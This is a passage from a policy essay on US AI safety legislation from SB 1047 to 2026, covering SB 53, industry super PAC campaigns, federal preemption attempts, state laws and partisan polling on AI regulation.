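| Safety plan | Must publish and follow one that meets a duty of reasonable care | Large developers must publish and follow a plan of their own design | Weakened |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
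| Testing | Must test for critical harm and record enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Must publish a report on each new model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Weakened |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Kept, mostly slower |
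| Whistleblowers | Protects employees generally, and some contractors and advisers | Protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Narrowed |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | None | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Smaller, but easier to impose |
| New regulatory board | Nine members | None | Dropped |
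| CalCompute | Planned, subject to funding | Planned, subject to funding | Kept |

SB 1047 would have set a standard of care for developers, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish their safety plans and penalises them for not following those plans. If a large developer writes a weak plan and follows it, the attorney general has little basis for seeking a penalty under SB 53. However, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report even if nobody has been hurt, while most of SB 1047's fines would have required harm or an imminent threat.

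### Overreach or a strong opening bid

Any harm from overreaching with SB 1047 is the difference between SB 53 and whatever California would have passed if Wiener had started with a modest bill. The gap between SB 53 and SB 1047 does not by itself measure that harm, because SB 1047 never became law and California therefore never had its stronger provisions to lose.

A modest bill might well have passed in 2024, since Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. Alexander doubted that any opponents would accept a weaker version, because he thought the industry had ignored the concessions already made. Ball's prediction held up better. SB 53 consisted largely of two of his three parts, and Anthropic fully supported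 it, while OpenAI and Meta opposed it much less than they had opposed SB 1047. On this view, starting with a strong bill delayed a California transparency law for frontier models by about a year, and may also have made the industry more determined to fight.

The argument for starting with a strong bill is that transparency looked moderate in 2025 only because people had seen SB 1047. This is plausible but hard to check. Without the fight over that bill, the working group might not have existed, and Newsom would have been under less pressure to sign something. But the companies also had another year to get used to publishing safety plans, and several were doing so voluntarily by then. Either the contrast with SB 1047 or this familiarity could explain why they accepted a law that required the plans.

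Kohler and Klaus partly blame SB 1047's failure on its early drafting and advise supporters to tailor later efforts, whereas Alexander blames political influence. Conway helped Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, including by donating $200,000, and reportedly lobbied against the bill. This evidence is circumstantial, and Alexander admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared. Opponents' reactions to the August amendments give each explanation some support. Anthropic softened its position once its objections were met, as Kohler and Klaus would expect. OpenAI came out against the bill after the amendments, and Pelosi did so as they were being announced, so the perjury clause can't have been their reason.

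The two accounts agree on more than this suggests. Kohler and Klaus's advice included a warning to supporters, but they also thought the bill's "trust but verify" approach worth keeping and wanted future laws to retain its independent audits. They pointed out that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mainly clarified an existing obligation. They wrote for an institution whose president was helping to lead Newsom's working group, which may have made them kinder to the veto, but their view of the bill's substance was close to the sponsors'.

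The perjury clause is the clearest mistake, because it added little protection and gave opponents their most alarming argument for months. There is less evidence that the veto made the bill's other ideas politically unusable. California dropped yearly independent audits in 2025, but Illinois required them by law in 2026.

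## Industry campaigns against state AI safety laws after 2024

The companies and investors that fought SB 1047 had to persuade one legislature and one governor. From 2025, parts of the industry worked nationally, financing election campaigns, lobbying in state capitals and asking the federal government to override state laws. If early safety advocates did lasting harm by provoking opponents, signs of it should appear in bills that legislators weakened, withdrew or never introduced.

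### Super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It took its model from the crypto super PAC Fairshake. As Sledge describes that model, an industry builds a very large fund, punishes candidates who oppose its preferred rules, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Politicians who have watched a colleague lose may then back down even if the industry spends nothing on their own races.

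The network's two leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist. According to HR NEWS, a main committee collects the money, while Think Big spends it on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without disclosing its donors.

The network claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filings at first showed only $50.3 million raised directly. After the June 2026 primaries, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) put the network's funding at $125 million, based on Federal Election Commission records.

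| Group | What it wants | Largest known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million together |
| Meta's four super PACs | Politicians friendly to AI | Meta, $65 million, of which it took back $25 million |
| Public First | Stricter safeguards | Anthropic, about $40 million |

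Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, ran its own committees. They backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI laws or data centre moratoriums. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), summarising *New York Times* reporting, says that two of the committees refunded Meta $25 million in July and August 2026. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

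Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Anthropic supplied about half of the group's first $80 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. That condition probably matters less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

The AI groups that wanted stricter rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones. By late June they had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by the other side, according to Transformer figures cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The stricter side was also ahead in the two networks' final totals. But AI investors gave through other channels too. Miller and colleagues count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz over the election cycle, mainly to help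 Republicans.

### Preemption, from the moratorium to a federal floor

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would spare companies from fighting in fifty legislatures. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption.

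In May 2025 the industry's allies in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to take it out. This was a heavy defeat, though not all 99 senators opposed the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same aims without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding.

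In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

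The main proposal in Congress was narrower. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and make rules for companies that use AI.

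Those three areas covered most of what California, New York and Illinois had legislated on, so the bill seriously threatened further state safety laws even though it was much narrower than the moratorium. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her new version has "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may keep stricter laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

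A federal floor would preserve much of the variation between state laws that companies wanted to abolish. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, Illinois requires yearly audits, while a federal law might require faster incident reports but fewer audits. A court would have to compare the two laws provision by provision or decide which was more protective overall.

By the end of 2026, the industry had failed to get a preemption statute, and the leading bill had moved away from what the industry wanted. The lawsuits and threats had more effect, at least in Colorado and Utah.

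### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act. When Jerry Nadler decided to retire from the U.S. House, Bores ran for his seat in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that Bores would be its first target.

The network spent about $8 million against him. By Rogelberg's count, groups that favour stricter regulation, including some outside the Public First network, spent about $19 million for him. Sledge attributes $21.3 million to the two main networks together, or 42% of their primary spending nationwide.

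Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second with about 35%. Nadler and the governor had endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. If that $10 million is counted as spending against Bores, outside groups spent about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him.

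Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take cues from either. Leading the Future defeated the law's author but got a congressman with much the same views on AI regulation.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, argues that the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin took the network's silence about Bores's defeat as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the loss.

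Calvin is probably right about the low starting point, although Axios gives no poll to confirm it. The polls in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* date from about March, after Leading the Future had already spent $1.95 million on attack advertisements. Each network shared its own:

| Candidate | Leading the Future's poll | Public First's poll | Result in June |
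|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 11% | 20% | About 35% |
| Micah Lasher | 6% | 19% | 39% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 23% | 18% | Distant third |

A third poll, for rival candidate George Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11%, so Public First's figure looks like the outlier. But in both networks' polls, Lasher gained more than Bores between March and June, even though he had not become a national figure in the fight over AI policy. Many voters were undecided in March, and both leading candidates would have risen as those voters made up their minds. Bores may have gained from the backlash, from $19 million of support or from being a strong candidate, and these figures can't show how much each contributed.

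Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 1047, thinks the winner matters less than the message to other politicians. He believes Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First wanted to show that they can count on help. He thought Public First had also failed, because it had wanted to boast of electing a champion of regulation. Lasher was expected to win anyway, and prediction markets had him well ahead in March.

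The attack also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that many OpenAI employees objected after the Bores race and that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to counter the industry's committees, launched the same month as the primary. Legislators considering an AI law could see that Bores lost, but also that $19 million went toward defending him.

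### The November results

Public First reported that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, or 59%. Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, or 85%, with two still uncalled when NDTV Profit published. These percentages are weak evidence of whether the money worked, because the networks chose different kinds of race. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats.

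Backing favourites inflated Fairshake's claimed success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

The AI networks had mixed results in contested races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, won her primary with $509,000 from Leading the Future, then lost in November after Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

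Public First did better with Manny Rutinel in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. But it also spent $960,000 in a primary on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who lost in November. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives these figures race by race.

Candidates who won with support from Leading the Future did not always take its side on AI policy. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

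Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, according to Stan. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, but it may work for blocking bills. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that a regulation bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a group that wants to block one doesn't need a majority, and access to a few dozen grateful members may be enough.

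Members also have to consider voters. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found by June that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, though it had risen faster than any other. In the November exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. These results are more consistent than they look, because people tend to say an issue matters when asked about it directly. But if politicians believe the exit poll, they have a reason to fear voters more than super PACs.

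### State laws that passed anyway

If the campaigns deterred legislators, fewer safety laws should have passed after August 2025, when Leading the Future launched. The record is mixed:

| Measure | Outcome | Concessions or pressure |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Authors had raised the revenue test to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Rewritten to follow California's law |
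| Utah transparency bill | Withdrawn in 2026 | White House pressed the sponsor to drop it |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Replaced in May 2026 by a weaker law | xAI and the Justice Department had sued |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Signed in 2026 | CCIA asked the governor for a veto |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Same definition of a frontier model as California |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed by the Legislature in 2026 | Both concern outside checks on AI |

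The RAISE Act is weaker evidence against deterrence than the fame of its author, Alex Bores, suggests. New York's legislators passed it in June 2025, before the Leading the Future network existed, so only Governor Kathy Hochul had to act on the bill under threat from that network. She signed it about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws and about a month after the network named Bores as its target. Signing it then took some courage, but she first obtained large concessions. The version legislators passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law has no such ban and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it.

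Companies had already prepared to comply with California's law, so a similar one in New York cost them little. Hochul could therefore sign an AI safety law without fighting the largest developers. The campaign against Bores punished a legislator for a law that two of those developers could accept in its final form.

Illinois is the best evidence that the campaigns did not intimidate legislators. In 2026, while the super PACs were spending heavily, the state required the yearly independent audits that California had dropped. The burden was still modest for a company that already published a safety plan under California's law, whose definitions Illinois kept.

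SB 813 and AB 1405 would have required less of developers than SB 1047. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had some protection in court. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set standards for their conduct. Bills like these create work for auditors and may even help developers, so passing them is weak evidence that legislators would defy the industry over a costly rule. They do suggest that interest in outside auditing continued after SB 1047 was defeated.

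The clearest retreats followed pressure from government, not super PAC spending. In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 law before any court had ruled on the suits against the original. The new law mainly requires companies to give notice, and EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He then won his June primary for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

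The table probably understates the deterrent effect, because nobody has counted the bills that legislators decided not to write, which would be the main result of successful deterrence. It does show that a transparency law could pass in several states when its sponsor persisted, especially if large developers didn't mind it. No state enacted a ban like SB 1047's on releasing dangerous models.

### Whether early advocates caused the opposition

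In December 2024, eight months before Leading the Future launched, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety advocates had tried to do too much with the policy window that ChatGPT opened. In his view, their early pushes had led to an organised and well-funded opposition, damaged leading figures and institutions politically, and made the downsides of regulation more visible. He did not think these pushes had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely to pass by 2028.

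Leicht's explanation starts with timing, since advocates asked for rules about dangers that had mostly not appeared yet. The burdens of such rules, such as paperwork and limits on developers, are immediate, but few people notice when a disaster has been prevented. To win support, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly, and officials remembered the descriptions better than the caveats. In his example of AI-assisted bioweapons, some officials came to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when later studies found limited risk from the models of the time.

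He also predicted that the coalition against SB 1047 would be easy to revive, because its members now knew one another and which arguments worked. He thought advocates should have used the first policy window to support government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which gain expertise and trust without imposing binding rules. The British and American institutes have survived under new names, which gives his view some support.

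Leicht forecast that the next push for safety legislation would face stronger opposition. The industry's political spending did rise enormously, but in California that push still produced a law, SB 53.

Kovacevich gave Rogelberg a different explanation, saying that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation and that none of this would necessarily have happened without that role. He leads a trade group on the other side, and the dates only partly fit his account. Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047 in August 2024 and had opposed the moratorium, but it endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, the month after Leading the Future launched. If he is right, the provocation came from a rich company rather than a small group of inexperienced advocates, which raises a different concern from the one about early entrants.

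A third explanation is that companies facing costly rules would have organised whenever the first serious bill came. The dates fit this explanation better. Leading the Future launched within two months of the Senate's vote against the moratorium, so the obvious motive is that investors had lost in Congress and wanted a friendlier Congress. The moratorium would have covered every kind of state AI rule, including those on discrimination, chatbots and deepfakes. Only a handful of the 1,134 bills that CCIA counted in 2025 dealt with frontier safety. Colorado's law, which drew two lawsuits, dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and AI safety groups had little to do with it. Meta also had data centres to defend, and the crypto industry had built Fairshake without any provocation from AI safety advocates.

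States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025. Of the legislators behind them, Leading the Future first targeted the author of a frontier safety act, and it spent more on his race than on any other. That choice is hard to explain if early advocacy made no difference. Early advocacy probably influenced when the industry organised and whom it attacked more than whether it organised at all. In the fight over SB 1047, investors gained campaign experience and learned who their opponents were. If advocates had waited until 2026 to propose their first bill, they would probably have faced a super PAC built for other purposes, whose leaders had more money than in 2024.

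The industry also created some of its own opposition. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), retelling a Politico investigation, dates the turning point to the attempted moratorium of May 2025. By that account, the attempt brought together consumer advocates, antitrust groups, technology policy veterans and AI engineers who feared what they had built, and they formed the coalition behind Public First. Its strongest themes were jobs, children's safety and above all data centres, which few early safety advocates had talked about.

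The other half of Leicht's argument, about the chance of a strong law, is still undecided, but that chance looks better at the end of 2026 than when he wrote. Trahan's rewritten bill would add audits and disclosure about AI systems that help to build their successors, and a House majority may well want to pass it. Leicht had allowed for this. He expected medium-sized harms to raise concern about AI with or without early advocacy, and AI-enabled hacks and data centres raised much of that concern in 2026. The early advocates mostly contributed legal text, so Trahan and Obernolte did not have to invent incident reports, published safety plans or the 10^26 threshold.

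Leicht added that his argument is weaker if AI might become dangerous suddenly, with no smaller disasters first, because waiting for a better moment would then mean waiting too long. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, so a bill needs at least four Republicans to reach a vote. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 votes.

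## When AI safety is identified with one political party

An AI safety bill in the new Congress will need some Republican votes in the Senate, and these will be harder to win if Republicans see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Early advocates can cause this problem even if they are skilled and their proposals are well drafted. They may persuade the people in power and get most of what they asked for, but leave AI safety associated with one party, which makes the other less willing to support it.

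### How an issue becomes a party badge

Few voters have time to study a technical subject, so they take cues from politicians they already like or dislike. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that these shortcuts are often unreliable, and that people rely on them especially when the science is far beyond what most of the public knows. AI policy is at least as technical as climate policy.

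Political scientists distinguish in-party cues, which draw people towards the positions of their own party's leaders, from out-party cues, which drive people away from the positions of the other party's leaders. People who follow politics closely need less guidance, but they use cues too, because holding the right positions shows that they belong.

Politicians then react to the voters. A Republican senator who would have accepted a mild rule has to consider primary voters who have learned that Democrats want such rules. If she opposes the rule, other Republicans may take her opposition as a cue. Each politician who takes a side makes it harder for the next one to break with their party, as in Arthur's model of path dependence.

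### The climate comparison

Before the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, Republicans and Democrats in the United States held similar beliefs about climate change. The gap between the shares of each party who worried about it a great deal grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 points in 2017, according to Gallup figures cited in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*.

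Many writers blame climate scepticism on a long campaign by industry and conservative think tanks to cast doubt on the science. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether it followed cues from politicians instead. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and an annual one from 1986. They used software to measure how often news coverage carried messages from politicians of each party, along with other possible causes of scepticism. Scepticism followed cues from politicians, above all from Democrats, and this was also true among Republicans.

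In an experiment with 3,000 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more sceptical views.

According to the two researchers' essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, at times more than half of news stories on climate change mentioned leading Democrats, while Republicans eventually appeared in fewer than 10%. Nearly all the Democratic messages favoured action. The Republican messages were mixed, and fewer than 20% of them cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, and the next year he appeared in more than half of Fox News's stories on climate change.

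The polls and news coverage can't prove that Democrats caused the scepticism, since something else may have moved both. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but it measured an immediate reaction to a single message, which is very different from years of news. Cues from people's own party matter as well. Another survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt climate change less if more Republicans in Congress accepted it. Merkley and Stecula also acknowledge that the industry campaign may have worked indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians.

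A hostile leader can also strengthen a cause among his opponents. According to *Backlash or reinforcement?*, belief in climate change seemed to grow among Democrats and independents after Trump's 2017 inauguration, while Republicans' beliefs hardly changed. If AI follows the same pattern, Trump's attacks on AI safety could both raise support for it and make it more of a Democratic cause.

Climate change is a poor example of damage by inexperienced newcomers, though, because Gore was among the best-known politicians in the country. The danger for AI advocates would come after they had persuaded somebody like him.

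### The rise and repeal of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report on models above the compute threshold and share the results of safety tests. It also directed agencies to address discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and much else, so a Republican who had nothing against safety tests could still object to the order.

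Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform and accused the order of imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. He would have revoked many of those anyway, but Republicans had singled this one out in their platform, so its link with Biden had clearly become a reason to attack it.

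Some of what AI safety advocates wanted from Biden's order survived. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 called for government tests of leading models for national security risks, and for research on how to understand and control AI systems. The Star-Telegram reports that on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a security review. Biden's order had made reporting compulsory. Republicans dropped the obligation but kept an interest in testing, which suggests that they objected more to regulation and to Biden than to the idea that AI might be dangerous.

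An executive order on AI can remain in force after the president who signed it leaves office. Biden left in place an order on the government's own use of AI that Trump had signed in December 2020.

### Hostility to a party and hostility to a donor network

Some hostility to AI safety advocates has been about who pays them. In October 2023, a few weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

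The fellows worked for Republican senators, including Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and for Democrats, including Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff "of both parties". He asked recipients to keep the plan off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't final, but the request made the network look secretive.

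The critics in the article were mostly academics and ethics experts, and did not accuse the network of helping Democrats. Deborah Raji of Berkeley thought the network would steer legislators away from harms AI was already causing. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also thought licences would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the organisation did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for the largest models would burden the richest companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

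Two years later, in October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar accusation. He said Anthropic was spreading fear to win regulation that suited it, and blamed the company for the rush of state AI bills. He was responding to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's essay about his own fear of the technology. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's AI policy. The accusation is at odds with one part of Clark's record, since he publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

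Critics on the left and right had thus made nearly the same complaint, that wealthy people were using fear to shape the rules. This can hurt AI safety even if neither party adopts or rejects the cause. Adding a Republican co-sponsor does not address the complaint, but disclosing donors and raising money from more people might.

In practice the two kinds of hostility overlap, because a Republican who already distrusts the donors will easily find reasons to think of them as Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, has been a major donor to Democrats. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, worked at the National Security Council under Barack Obama.

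### What polls show about each party's voters

In Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited (Tech Brew, 2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the parties were level in June 2025, in a survey of 5,023 US adults. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited had fallen nine points since 2023, to 50%, while the share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

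Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned in 2025, which could reflect agreement or could be temporary. If Democrats keep growing more worried and Republicans less, a gap will open between them. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults found that 52% of the public overall was more concerned than excited about AI, hardly any change from 2025.

In most poll questions about AI regulation, majorities in both parties support it. The figures below come from Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) and the Star-Telegram's report of a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.

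| Poll | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest should come first | 77% | 83% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Support a formal review process for models | 64% | 76% |
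| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 61% | 82% |
| Annenberg, 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |

In a poll of about 1,000 people, including 400 from each party, sampling error can shift the gap between the parties by about seven points in either direction. The small gaps in the Vanderbilt and Fox News polls may therefore be due to chance.

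The two widest gaps, in the last two rows, are on questions which imply that the present government has fallen short. Republicans may hear these partly as criticism of Trump. Trust in the government follows the same pattern. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats were now more sceptical than Republicans, the reverse of 2024, when Biden was president. CBS News found that most Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

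The partisan gap on catastrophic risk may be growing, although the evidence comes from polls that asked different questions. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reported a survey from late 2025 in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rated the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI as high. In the same poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. Part of the difference between the two polls may be partisan, but "high risk of extinction" is also a stronger claim than "threaten the future".

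Democrats and Republicans divide most clearly over whether to work with other countries on AI. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other nations, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but disagreed about whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters cared particularly about staying ahead. A proposal for an international treaty is therefore more likely to split voters by party than a proposal for audits.

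Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI. In September 2026, a New York Times and Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Republican and Democratic voters also held similar views on climate change before 1997, so their similar views on AI today are only weak evidence that the parties will keep agreeing.

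### Republicans who want AI rules

Some of the strongest proposals to regulate AI have had Republican sponsors. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licences for advanced AI. Two years later they introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, said at a 2023 hearing that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In May 2025, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

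Republicans outside Washington have resisted the industry too. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium on state AI laws days before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican-controlled Texas enacted an AI law in June 2025, though it addresses issues such as discrimination and encouraging self-harm rather than frontier models. That month, New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1, with most of its Republicans in favour.

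The AI industry spends money on both parties. Leading the Future has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, which suggests its donors think both parties can be persuaded. Public First, which opposes Leading the Future, has also spent money supporting Republican candidates.

The three states with frontier safety laws, California, New York and Illinois, all had Democratic governors and legislatures. The Republican sponsor of Utah's bill withdrew it under White House pressure and still won his primary, so Republican voters don't seem to have been the obstacle.

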